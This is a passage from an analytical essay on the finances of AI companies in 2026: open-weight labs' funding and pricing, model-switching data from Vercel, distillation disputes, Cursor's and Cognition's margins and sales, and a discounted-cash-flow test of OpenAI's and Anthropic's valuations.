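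The lock-up matters especially to venture funds. *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026) reported in July that expiring lock-ups were about to free $11.5 billion of shares for sale. MiniMax's early backers therefore couldn't sell their stakes when the value peaked in March.

MiniMax's shares fell below their listing price in October even though its annualised revenue had reached $800 million in August, more than three times its first-half pace, according to headlines in Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). The shares rose as much as 48% on 4 December, the day after MiniMax announced its M4 model. By MiniMax's own count, M4 came first among Chinese open models on 27 of 30 tests, but it trails the best closed models from abroad.

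### Moonshot's and Mistral's private money

Moonshot has stayed private. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, led a round of about $1 billion in 2024 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. It reportedly supplied part of its share as cloud credits, much as Microsoft did for OpenAI. Moonshot raised another $500 million at the end of 2025 at a valuation of $4.3 billion, and within weeks it was seeking a valuation of $10 billion or more.

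Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023 by former researchers from DeepMind and Meta, raised its early money from venture firms. Its largest investor is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. In September 2025 ASML put €1.3 billion into a €1.7 billion round at a valuation of €11.7 billion, which gave it a stake of about 11%. ASML expected to use Mistral's models in its own products. European companies and governments also have reason to support Mistral because it gives them a supplier outside the United States and China. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million from a group of banks to equip a data centre near Paris with Nvidia chips.

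These totals are approximate, and Moonshot's leaves out money raised later in 2026.

| Developer | Capital raised |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | $1.7 billion, including its listing |
| MiniMax | $2.1 billion, including its listing |
| Moonshot | At least $2 billion by early 2026 |
| Mistral | €2.8 billion from shares, plus $830 million of debt |
| Anthropic | $141.1 billion by June 2026 |
| OpenAI | $168.6 billion committed in three rounds from October 2024 to March 2026 |

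*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) lists Anthropic's May 2026 round at $65 billion. On these figures, that round was about seven times what the four open-weight companies had raised from shareholders.

### Selling what anyone can download

Open-weight developers mostly earn money by running their models for other people. Running the largest models well takes many expensive chips and skilled engineers, so most customers would rather buy tokens than a cluster. Zhipu got 86.5% of its first-half revenue this way. MiniMax got 63% from its developer platform and related business services and the rest from its own products, including a video generator. DeepSeek and Moonshot also sell access, and Moonshot sells subscriptions to its Kimi assistant. Mistral relies more on adapting models for large organisations and installing them where the customer's data is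 already stored. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $400 million.

Giving the weights away brings in users whom a small company could not afford to reach through advertising. Zhipu argues that wide distribution also gets its models feedback from real tasks. But under a permissive licence such as the one Zhipu chose for GLM 5.2, a cloud company can sell access to the model and pay Zhipu nothing. The developer then competes with other companies selling its own model, and one with cheaper chips can undercut it. MiniMax plans to release M4's weights only after safety testing, some weeks after it began selling access, so for a short time it will be the only company selling the model.

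### Three months behind, on some tests

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models as the number of days between a closed model reaching a score and an open one matching it. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

The gap used to be much larger. According to SemiAnalysis, open models did not catch up with OpenAI's March 2023 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, until Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. DeepSeek's V3 took about seven months to match GPT-4o.

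Other measures are less favourable to open models than Raschka's. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will do on a customer's own work.

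Because models improve quickly, a lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). If the best closed model can complete half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, the best open one can complete half of those that take about seven hours. But a customer whose tasks take two hours may not notice any difference.

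### What buyers did in mid-2026

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway through which software companies send requests to many models. Its customers can change models with one line of code, so they can leave a lab more easily than almost any other customers. This makes the gateway a severe test of whether a lab can charge more. The table uses Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) for June and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) for July.

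| Share of Vercel's gateway | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight labs, tokens | 29% | 36% |
| Open-weight labs, spending | Under 4% | 8.6% |
| Anthropic, tokens | 32% | 30% |
| Anthropic, spending | 61% | 65% |

Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other labs in July, up from 3.4 times in June. Total spending on the gateway grew 37% in July, so although the four open-weight labs' share of spending more than doubled, spending on everything else still rose by about 30%. So far, cheap models seem to have led to more new work than they have displaced from expensive ones.

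The average price per token fell 13.6% in July because customers moved routine work to cheaper models. If they had kept the same mix of models, the average price would have stayed flat. Three in four large users changed at least a tenth of their mix within the month. Google lost the most, particularly in personal assistants, where DeepSeek's share of tokens more than tripled. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic collected more than 80% of the money.

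Two newer models, Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2, are harder for the leading labs to dismiss. They accounted for nearly all of the increase in spending on open-weight labs' models, at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token, and were winning some of the long coding and office tasks that closed labs had dominated. By 22 August, open-weight models' share of tokens had reached a record 62%, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). This share is a poor guide to revenue, because in June the same labs collected few dollars for 29% of the tokens.

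Vercel values every request at the list price, so it misses discounts. It also counts only open-weight labs that serve their own models, which leaves out anyone who buys Kimi from another provider or runs it privately. Vercel profits when customers use several models, so its commentary deserves some caution, although its figures often favour a single lab.

In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Fradkin studied three model releases on OpenRouter, a similar service, and found that customers adopted better models quickly, with demand settling within a few weeks. Some releases took users from existing models, while others mostly added new use. Many applications used several models at once.

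Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng (2025) extended this in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability, yet closed models kept most of the market. The study estimated a short-run price elasticity just above one. At that level, a lab that cuts its price by 10% sells a little over 10% more tokens, so its revenue hardly changes while its computing bill rises. A lab therefore gains little from a price cut unless the cut keeps customers who would otherwise leave.

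OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who want to be able to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that large companies with negotiated contracts and software tested with a particular model probably switch more slowly. This gives a closed lab more time to recover its training costs.

### Will prices fall to the cost of computing?

Some people expect prices to collapse because a lab can't stop others from selling a model it has published. Several cloud companies can offer the same weights, and customers will choose the cheapest, which pushes the price down towards the cost of chips and electricity. On this view, a closed lab can charge more only for what its model does better, and only until the next open release.

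Zhipu's prices support this view better than its executives' comments do. The company doubled its average price for model access between January and August 2026. In April, a JP Morgan analyst quoted by China Daily (2026) saw the rise so far as a sign that customers were paying for quality and reliability. But in August Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash, which it says outperforms GLM 5.2 at a tenth of the price. Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices too, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

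Such a fall in prices would make research harder to fund long before it made serving customers unprofitable. If Anthropic had charged half its actual prices for the same usage in the first half of 2026, its gross margin would still have been about 71%, but its gross profit of $5.7 billion would have covered only 59% of its research and development spending.

The opposing argument is that a token is a small part of what a task costs. Suppose a closed model charges $1 for a task and fails 5% of the time, while an open one charges 20 cents and fails 8% of the time. The buyer should pay for the closed model whenever:

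**extra price < difference in failure rates × cost of a failure**

Here the closed model costs 80 cents more and its failure rate is three percentage points lower, so it is worth buying if a failure costs more than about $27. A mistake that wastes an hour of an engineer's time easily costs that much, while a bad product description probably doesn't. This fits Vercel's data. In June, Anthropic took at least 72% of spending in coding, back-office work and building applications, where mistakes are expensive. Tunguz (2025), a venture investor, saw the same division on OpenRouter in late 2025, where closed labs kept their pricing power for critical work.

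The premium can shrink even if open models stay three months behind. If the closed model's failure rate falls to 1% and the open model's to 1.6%, a failure has to cost more than $133 to justify the same 80-cent premium. The closed lab then has to find harder tasks at which the open model still fails often. OpenAI and Anthropic have done this repeatedly since DeepSeek's release, as longer coding tasks replaced short questions, but they have to keep doing it to hold their prices.

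The evidence up to July supports the second argument where the work is expensive and the first nearly everywhere else. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, predicts a similar split in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), with open models winning a growing share of repetitive automation. An investor in a closed lab should therefore ask how much of the lab's forecast revenue comes from work that is difficult now but will be routine in two years.

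In mid-2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz signed a public letter supporting open-weight models. Axios suggested that they see such models as a source of demand. Nvidia sells chips regardless of which model runs on them. Andreessen Horowitz's interests are more divided because it helped lead OpenAI's March round, but the start-ups it funds benefit from cheaper models.

### Distillation and who pays for the frontier

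Investors in closed models may have indirectly funded some of the development of open ones through distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek did this openly with R1, using about 800,000 examples to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Distilling a competitor's closed model is more contentious because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

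OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later replied that it had not done so deliberately, though web pages it collected may have contained some. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in stricter export controls, but its figures were specific and came from its own records.

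The labs object because these exchanges cost far less than the research they help a competitor copy. At $15 per million tokens, all 16 million exchanges would have cost $480,000 if each produced 2,000 tokens, or $4.8 million if each produced 20,000. The larger sum is about a two-thousandth of Anthropic's research budget for the following half-year. A competitor that can copy even a small part of that research for a few million dollars has little reason to repeat it, and Anthropic's investors have paid for some of the competitor's progress.

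But distillation can't explain all of it. A developer still needs a capable model to train and its own engineers to run it cheaply, and DeepSeek's published methods have also helped other labs. American companies copy too, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. Closed labs trained their own models on large amounts of text without paying the authors, which makes it harder for them to argue that learning from someone else's work is always theft.

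How long a closed lab's lead lasts depends partly on whether open developers rely more on distillation or on their own research. If they rely mainly on distillation, they can follow the frontier closely but will struggle to pass it. Closed labs can then widen the gap by checking customers' identities, blocking suspicious accounts and hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning, though each of these measures also inconveniences paying customers. If open developers rely mostly on their own research, blocking accounts will slow them only a little, and investors in closed labs will need a better reason to expect the lead to last.

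Lambert thinks closed labs may get such a reason from training directly on feedback from their users. A competitor can copy a model's answers, but it can't easily see whether the customer kept the code. Zhipu wants that kind of feedback too, but users who run GLM on their own computers don't have to send any.

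## Application companies: Cursor, Cognition and the cost of buying models

Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, and can see which of the models' suggestions programmers keep. Most of those models have come from Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, so Anysphere is an application company, meaning one that sells a product built largely on models it buys from others. Such a company can win customers without paying for a large training run, so a venture fund can afford to back it from the start. But its computing bill rises with use, and the labs it buys from can sell their own products to the same customers.

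### Cursor's growth and funding

Four students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Anysphere in 2022 and released Cursor the following year. Its annualised revenue was $100 million in early 2025, according to Techzine. By June 2026 it was about $4 billion, according to a Forbes figure cited by Amplifying, a site that tracks AI coding tools. By comparison, Zoom, founded in 2011, had revenue of $330.5 million in its last full year before listing.

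The next table shows what investors paid. The last column is based on the $60 billion SpaceX agreed to pay for the company in June 2026. It accounts for dilution from later rounds but not from new employee shares.

| Round | New money | Post-money valuation | Annualised revenue at about that time | Value of $1 at the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $60 million | $400 million | Not published | $121 |
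| Around January 2025 | $105 million | $2.6 billion | $100 million | $19 |
| June 2025 | $900 million | $9.9 billion | $500 million | $5.60 |
| November 2025 | $2.3 billion | $29.3 billion | $1 billion | $2.05 |

A fund that bought a tenth of Anysphere in August 2024 would have paid $40 million. After dilution, its stake would have been worth about $4.8 billion, enough to return a $500 million fund more than nine times. Anysphere raised about $3.4 billion before the sale, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing in the first quarter of 2026.

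### A negative gross margin

Cursor seems to have made a small gross profit at first, according to people close to the company whom the blogger ethanding cites in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*. That would mean the losses came with growth. The product also changed from mostly completing the next few lines of code to running agents that read many files and call a model dozens of times for one request.

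According to *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025), Anysphere's gross margin was negative by August 2025. The company lost the most on individual developers who used their subscriptions heavily, and much of that money went to Anthropic. Anysphere was in no danger of running out of cash, since it had about $1 billion in reserves and only around 150 employees.

Cursor's gross margin was −23% in the quarter to January 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, which means it spent $1.23 to deliver each dollar of revenue. The true cost was probably higher, because Cursor counted some of its inference as marketing. Casado and Bornstein's warning about costs hidden in research and development also applies to the marketing budget.

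### A $20 subscription

A popular product can lose money on its heaviest users. Suppose a coding tool charges $20 a month and spends a fixed $2 per subscriber on hosting and payment fees. Its only other direct cost is models, so it loses money on any subscriber whose model use costs more than $18 a month.

| Subscribers | Out of 100 | Model cost each | Gross profit each | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
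| Light | 60 | $2 | $16 | 80% |
| Typical | 30 | $10 | $8 | 40% |
| Heavy | 10 | $80 | −$62 | −310% |
| All | 100 | $12.20 | $5.80 | 29% |

The ten heavy users account for two thirds of the model bill. If all ten cancelled, monthly gross profit would rise from $580 to $1,200, whereas an ordinary software company would probably lose profit if its heaviest users left.

At a flat price, the company's gross margin also falls if all subscribers find the product more useful and use it more. The next table shows the margin as use grows, with a flat price and with two remedies. The first is routing, where the software sends 70% of the work to a model that costs a fifth as much. The second is a usage charge, where the $20 subscription covers $20 of model costs and the subscriber pays cost plus 20% for anything more.

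| | Use as above | 50% more use | Twice the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software, with only the $2 of other costs | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Flat price | 29% | −2% | −32% |
| Flat price with routing | 63% | 50% | 36% |
| Charge for use | 48% | 37% | 28% |

Routing requests to a cheaper model works only if customers don't notice the difference. Charging for use works only if heavy users stay when their monthly bill rises, in this example from $20 to $92. Neither remedy stops the margin from falling as use grows, because light and typical users still pay a flat $20 however much of their allowance they use.

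### The pricing change of June 2025

Cursor's $20 plan originally included 500 fast requests a month, and a short question usually counted the same as a long agent task. On 16 June 2025, Cursor replaced this with $20 of model use at the labs' own prices and offered a $200 plan to people who needed much more.

Many subscribers did not understand the new limit until they reached it. Some used up their allowance within days and then received unexpected charges. On 4 July Michael Truell, the chief executive, apologised, and the company offered refunds for such charges since the change.

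The change made economic sense, since a price per request did not protect Cursor when requests grew longer. But it passed the uncertainty on to customers, who can't easily tell in advance how many tokens a task will need. Cursor's margin was also still well below zero six months later. The company could not simply charge heavy users their full cost, because by then those users had alternatives.

### Claude Code and Codex

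Anthropic released Claude Code, its own coding agent, as a preview in February 2025. OpenAI followed that spring with Codex. A programmer could now subscribe directly to the lab that made the model.

Anthropic's executives had privately assured Cursor's managers that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major business, according to 鲍's history of Cursor, *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*. By February 2026 Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's, and some developers were announcing on social media that they had switched to it.

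Anthropic could offer heavy users a better price than Cursor because it paid only the cost of running its models. Its gross margin was 85% in the first half of 2026, so a dollar of tokens cost it about 15 cents to provide. Suppose both companies charge $20, and a subscriber uses $40 of Claude at list price. Anthropic spends $6 and makes $14, while Cursor pays $40 and loses $20. Cursor probably negotiated a discount, and Anthropic's true margin may be nearer 66% after partners' fees, but Anthropic would still make more than $6 on that subscriber.

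Cursor had some influence as a large customer, though perhaps less than its employees believe. 鲍 repeats one employee's claim that Cursor once supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. This can't be true of 2024 as a whole. Cursor's annualised revenue had only reached $100 million by early 2025, so it must have earned less than that in 2024, when Anthropic took in $386 million. Even if Cursor had spent all its revenue on Anthropic's models, it would have supplied at most about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. The figure may describe a short period or only part of Anthropic's sales.

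OpenAI had invested in Anysphere's seed round and once tried to buy the company. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Dotan thought the model might rescue Cursor by giving it a strong alternative to Claude. An application company can bargain with a lab only if it can buy a comparable model elsewhere. While one lab's model is clearly the best for the job, that lab can charge for most of its advantage over the next best model.

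### Composer and the sale to SpaceX

Cursor launched Composer, its own coding model, in late 2025. In January 2026, Truell told employees at an urgent all-hands meeting to cancel unnecessary meetings, because the company had to build its own models. Composer 2.5, released in May, is built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, although Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work itself.

Composer 2.5 costs developers $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. That is a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.5 at its launch in November 2025. The article also reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents and second on cost per task. An open-weight model was a cheap way for a company of Cursor's size to stop depending entirely on its competitors.

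By April 2026 Cursor had a slightly positive gross margin, which The Next Web (2026) credited to Composer and cheaper outside models. According to Sacra, Cursor made money on large businesses, which supplied about 60% of its revenue, but still lost money on individual developers. If Cursor was just breaking even overall and had a 30% margin on its business customers, its margin on everyone else would have been roughly −45%.

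That month Cursor was close to raising about $2 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Andreessen Horowitz was to help lead the round and Nvidia planned to take part, according to Bloomberg's *Cursor In Talks to Raise $2 Billion at Over $50 Billion Value* (2026). Four days later, SpaceX announced an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year. Otherwise it would pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work, about three times what Cursor had ever raised.

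In *SpaceX x Cursor*, an analysis for PitchBook, Granda (2026) expected SpaceX to buy Cursor only if Cursor trained a leading coding model on xAI's computers. Granda saw the offer as an admission that xAI was behind, and put the price at 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue of $2 billion. The multiple falls to 22 using The Information's March revenue figure of $2.7 billion, and to 15 using June revenue of about $4 billion.

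The price looks much higher relative to gross profit. If "slightly positive" meant a gross margin of 5%, SpaceX paid 300 times annualised gross profit. Snowflake, an expensive share when it listed, sold for about 110 times. SpaceX must therefore have been paying mostly for things that did not yet earn a profit, such as Cursor's engineers, its business customers and its records of how programmers work. Musk had already said that Grok improved markedly after training on a large amount of Cursor's data.

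SpaceX signed a binding agreement on 16 June to buy Cursor entirely with its own shares, according to Quartz (2026). It completed the purchase on 14 August and issued about 389.29 million shares to Cursor's shareholders, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. Those shares were worth $53.0 billion at that day's price of $136.20. Employees' options and unvested shares probably account for most of the rest of the $60 billion. Because Cursor's investors were paid in shares, their returns depended on SpaceX's share price until they could sell.

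Cursor told customers that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that are cheaper to run. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* explains that a company with its own chips has an advantage if coding tools compete on cost per task. But as long as Anthropic is paying high rents for the same kind of capacity, SpaceX gives up rent on every chip it uses for Cursor.

The sale also threatens what Granda considers Cursor's best defence, that users can choose whichever lab's model works best. If SpaceX pushes them towards Grok, some will leave. Outsiders can't tell whether Cursor's margin has improved since the purchase, because SpaceX reports a single revenue figure for its whole AI division. Gerut's coverage of the third quarter also gives a single figure.

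### Cognition and what remained of Windsurf

Cognition makes Devin, an agent that works on whole programming tasks without constant supervision. In mid-2025 Cognition was much smaller than Cursor. It grew partly by buying Windsurf, another AI code editor, after two larger companies had competed for it.

OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. While that deal was pending, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude because it did not want to supply a company OpenAI was about to own. The purchase then fell through. In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion, nearly twice Windsurf's last valuation of $1.25 billion, to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. The deal was similar to those for Inflection and Character.AI.

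Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf a few days later, including the product, the brand, more than 350 business customers and about $82 million of annualised revenue. Devin brought in $73 million at the time, so the purchase more than doubled Cognition's sales. Most of Windsurf's employees joined Cognition, giving it a sales team it had lacked. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude once OpenAI was no longer the buyer. The loss of access probably matters more to investors, because a supplier had damaged Windsurf's product within days for a reason unrelated to how Windsurf served its customers.

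Investors valued Cognition at $10.2 billion in September 2025. A year later it raised $2 billion at a $48 billion valuation, when its revenue was near $900 million, according to *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (Riley, 2026). By late October it was considering another round at a valuation of $70 billion to $80 billion, according to *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation* (Dina, 2026).

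*Cognition AI Discusses $2 Billion Raise at $75 Billion Valuation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November Cognition was discussing raising at least $2 billion at a valuation of about $75 billion, but that it had announced nothing and the terms could still change. *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn* (Dina, 2026) quotes Zitron asking "Why does this company need $5bn". That is a fair question about a company that can buy models by the token. Training its own models or subsidising heavy users could easily use up the money, but either would make Cognition look less like a software company.

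Investors valued Cognition at $48 billion, or 53 times revenue, more than three times the multiple SpaceX paid for Cursor. Cognition's revenue had grown about sixfold since it bought Windsurf, which explains part of the price. Cognition may also benefit from Cursor's sale, since customers who want a coding company that isn't owned by a lab now have one fewer option. It has not published a gross margin, so outsiders can't tell whether it earns a gross profit on its sales.

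### Charging by seat, by use or by result

Harvey sells AI tools to law firms, usually at a fixed price per lawyer, which press reports have put at around $1,200 a month. Its gross margin would be 93% on a lawyer who used $80 worth of tokens, as the heavy programmer in the example did, and about two-thirds on one who used $400 worth. Flat pricing is much less risky when the seat costs 60 times as much and the customer's own time is expensive.

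Harvey's software also selects between models. The company began with OpenAI, whose start-up fund was one of its first investors, and added models from Anthropic and Google in 2025. It reached $100 million of annualised revenue that August, and investors valued it at $11 billion in March 2026. Its business is much smaller than Cursor's, but law firms take longer to replace a supplier than individual programmers do.

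High prices also attract the labs. On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released a legal add-on for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. On 3 February, shares of Thomson Reuters and RELX, which own large legal databases, each fell by more than a tenth. The falls reflected investors' fear rather than lost customers. Neither company is a start-up, but Harvey, which is one, sells to many of the same firms.

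Cognition mainly sells by use. In April 2025 it reduced Devin's entry price from $500 a month to $20 and charged $2.25 for each unit of the agent's work. This protects the margin, but customers pay even when the agent fails. Some companies therefore charge by result. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges 99 cents each time its agent, Fin, resolves a customer's question. With this kind of pricing:

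**gross margin = 1 − cost of an attempt ÷ (chance of success × price of a result)**

An application company that charges by result can profit from a more expensive model. If each attempt at a task costs the company 30 cents, succeeds 60% of the time and earns $1 when it does, the margin is 50%. A better model that costs 36 cents per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time raises the margin to 55%. A company that charges a flat subscription instead wants the cheapest model its users will tolerate. Charging by result works only if the company and its customer can agree on what counts as success. A resolved support question is easy to count, but a lawyer and a software company could disagree over whether a contract review succeeded.

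### Surveys of margins and retention

Cursor is an extreme case. The investment firm ICONIQ surveyed about 300 executives at software companies with AI products and published the results in January 2026. The executives reported average gross margins on those products of 41% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, and expected 52% in 2026.

In August 2025 the venture firm Bessemer Venture Partners compared two groups of ten successful AI start-ups. The fastest-growing group averaged about $40 million of annualised revenue in its first year of sales, with gross margins of about 25%. The other group averaged $3 million, with margins of about 60%. The comparison is weak evidence about start-ups in general, because it covers only twenty companies chosen for their success and Bessemer invests in such companies. Still, the difference is consistent with Cursor's history, since a company can grow quickly by selling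 access to models below cost.

Retention evidence is weaker and mostly covers small companies. ChartMogul, which sells subscription-tracking software and is not an investor, reported in 2025 that companies built around AI had net revenue retention of 48%, rising to 85% for those charging more than $250 a month. Even at 85%, existing customers were spending less than a year earlier, whereas Zoom's and Snowflake's were spending far more when those companies listed. Many cheap AI products had attracted people who only wanted to try them, so the 48% average probably understates how well business products keep their customers.

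In 2020 Casado and Bornstein found that AI companies often spent a quarter or more of their revenue on cloud computing, and they estimated gross margins of 50% to 60%. ICONIQ's averages for 2024 and 2025 are even lower, so their essay's main warning has held up well. They also warned that AI companies would find it hard to keep rivals away with technology or data alone, which fits what happened to Cursor in 2025.

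Some of the costs the essay described have become less important. Many companies then spent 10% to 15% of revenue on cleaning and labelling data, and often had to retrain models for each new customer. General-purpose models now handle many of the unusual requests that caused this work. Because the labs took over the training, application companies escaped much of the expense, but the essay did not predict that they would come to depend on a few suppliers that also wanted their customers.

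### Who keeps the profit

Casado described two possible futures in the a16z interview with Latent Space. In one, models improve so generally that a lab can replace the products built on them just by spending more on training. If a lab can raise three times as much money in each round, it may eventually outspend the combined total of all the application companies that buy its models. In the other, rivals quickly catch up with each new model, software remains complicated, and many companies find room to build on whichever model suits them.

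Claude Code is the best evidence for the first view. It overtook Cursor in about a year, even though Anthropic had reportedly described it as research. Cursor then sold itself to a company with its own models and chips. If this pattern is general, application companies are mostly showing the labs which markets are worth entering, and the labs will then take the profit.

But Cursor's revenue doubled in the four months after Claude Code passed it, so customers were not simply moving from one to the other. Cursor also replaced part of the supply of models it bought with its own model, Composer, within months, helped by an open-weight model that no American lab could withdraw. Most of Vercel's large users changed their mix of models within a month. An application company that can switch models this quickly is in a strong position as long as several labs sell models good enough for its customers.

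The freedom to switch between models can also hurt an application company. According to The Next Web, businesses annoyed by Cursor's price rises have been moving to free, open-source tools that send each task to a cheap model, and some claim savings of 97%. That figure probably comes from unusually favourable cases. Still, customers can learn to switch between models themselves, so an application has to offer something harder to replace, such as close links to a firm's own records or responsibility for the finished work.

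The evidence so far favours the labs in coding, where they have the most reason to compete and users switch easily. There is too little evidence to judge other applications. A venture fund that can't afford a meaningful stake in a lab has to invest before the outcome is clear. If it expects the labs to absorb applications, it should buy into application companies very early and sell when a rich company makes an offer, as the first investors in Cursor could. Its return then depends on a buyer with a strategic reason to pay far more than the profits justify, and such buyers may disappear if AI spending falls.

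If the fund expects applications to keep their customers, it can hold its shares for years and value the companies much like software companies with lower margins. It should then ask for gross margin by type of customer, after all inference costs, and for retention among customers who have already tried a lab's own product. Casado also sees good investments in databases, monitoring tools and other traditional software that does not resell tokens. Many of these companies struggle to get investors' attention because they grow more slowly than Cursor did, though he thinks fivefold growth in a large market should satisfy anyone.

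The entry price still matters under either view. A fund that invested at Cognition's proposed $75 billion valuation would need the company to reach $225 billion to triple its money, before accounting for dilution. At that entry price, an application company is nearly as inaccessible to most venture funds as the labs that supply its models.

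## What the prices of OpenAI and Anthropic assume

Dozens of listed companies are already as large as Cognition would have to become, but OpenAI and Anthropic were each priced at more than $1 trillion by late November 2026. One way to test such a price is to calculate the sales that would justify it. Peterson, of the University of Poitiers, did this in October 2026, using OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion and Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion.

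### From the price to the revenue

A company is worth the cash it will eventually produce for its owners, reduced for the time they have to wait. An investor who wants 15% a year should pay only 25 cents today for a dollar that arrives in ten years, because 25 cents growing at 15% becomes a dollar by then. Peterson adds up ten years of free cash flow on this basis, then adds the value of everything after the tenth year:

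**λP = Σ Rₜmₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ + q × Rₙmₙ(1 + g) ÷ [(r − g)(1 + r)ⁿ]**

Σ sums over each year t from 1 to n. Revenue grows by the same percentage every year, and the cash margin rises in a straight line.

| Symbol | Meaning | Reference case |
|---|---|---|
| P | Announced post-money valuation | $852 billion or $965 billion |
| λ | Part of that price the business itself has to be worth | 1 |
| n | Years of fast growth | 10 |
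| R₀ | Annualised revenue at the start | $24 billion or $47 billion |
| Rₜ | Revenue in year t; Rₙ is the unknown | Solved for |
| mₜ | Free cash flow as a share of revenue in year t | From −10% at the start to 25% in year ten |
| r | Discount rate, the yearly return investors want | 15% |
| g | Growth after year n | 2% |
| q | Weight given to cash after year n | 1 |

OpenAI then needs revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten, which would require sales to grow by 49% a year for a decade. Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion, which would require growth of 41% a year over the same period. The next table shows how much these figures change under different assumptions.

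| Assumptions | OpenAI, year-ten revenue | Anthropic, year-ten revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| Cash margin reaches 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| Discount rate of 10% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| Both of these changes | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| Cash losses for five years, none gained in the sixth | $1,440 billion | $1,634 billion |
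| Cash after year ten counts half (q = 0.5) | $2,168 billion | $2,389 billion |

The assumptions matter a great deal, since the easiest case requires only about a quarter of the revenue in the reference case. A 40% cash margin looks generous. On a similar measure, ServiceNow, an established business-software company, kept 34.5% of its revenue in its 2025 financial year, and the consultancy Accenture kept 15.6%. A 15% discount rate looks strict for a listed company, since analysts of Anthropic's listing used 10% to 12%. The row with a 10% discount rate and a 25% margin is probably the fairest guide, and it still requires each lab to bring in more than $500 billion in revenue a year.

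### Cash after the tenth year

In the reference case, the last term of the formula starts from OpenAI's free cash flow in year ten, which is 25% of $1.32 trillion, or $330 billion. Multiplying by 1.02 and dividing by 0.13 gives about $2.6 trillion, the value in year ten of all later cash. Dividing that by 1.15 to the tenth power, which is 4.05, gives $640 billion today. So three quarters of the $852 billion price is for cash that OpenAI would produce after 2036. In the easiest case the share is about 80%, because a lower discount rate makes later cash worth more today.

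OpenAI therefore has to stay ahead for much longer than any lab has so far. If it grew as assumed but stopped producing cash after year twenty, it would be worth $193 billion less today, nearly a quarter of the price. Rivals have been matching the best models within months, and a lab will have to replace its chips several times over those twenty years.

OpenAI's value depends more on its later years than on its early losses. Peterson replaced OpenAI's first five years of cash flow with the $278 billion deficit from its July forecast, and the revenue it needed in year ten rose from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion. Halving the value of the later years raised the required revenue to $2.17 trillion. A bad 2027 would therefore hurt OpenAI's value most if it showed that customers will keep leaving, though a good year wouldn't prove that they will stay. A ten-year venture fund also can't collect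 the later cash itself, so it has to sell its stake to someone who expects that cash to arrive.

The reference case is harsh because it values OpenAI in year ten at less than eight times its yearly free cash flow, which is low for a dominant company that is still growing. If investors wanted returns of 15% a year for the first ten years but only 10% after that, the required revenue would fall to about $890 billion.

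### The prices of November 2026

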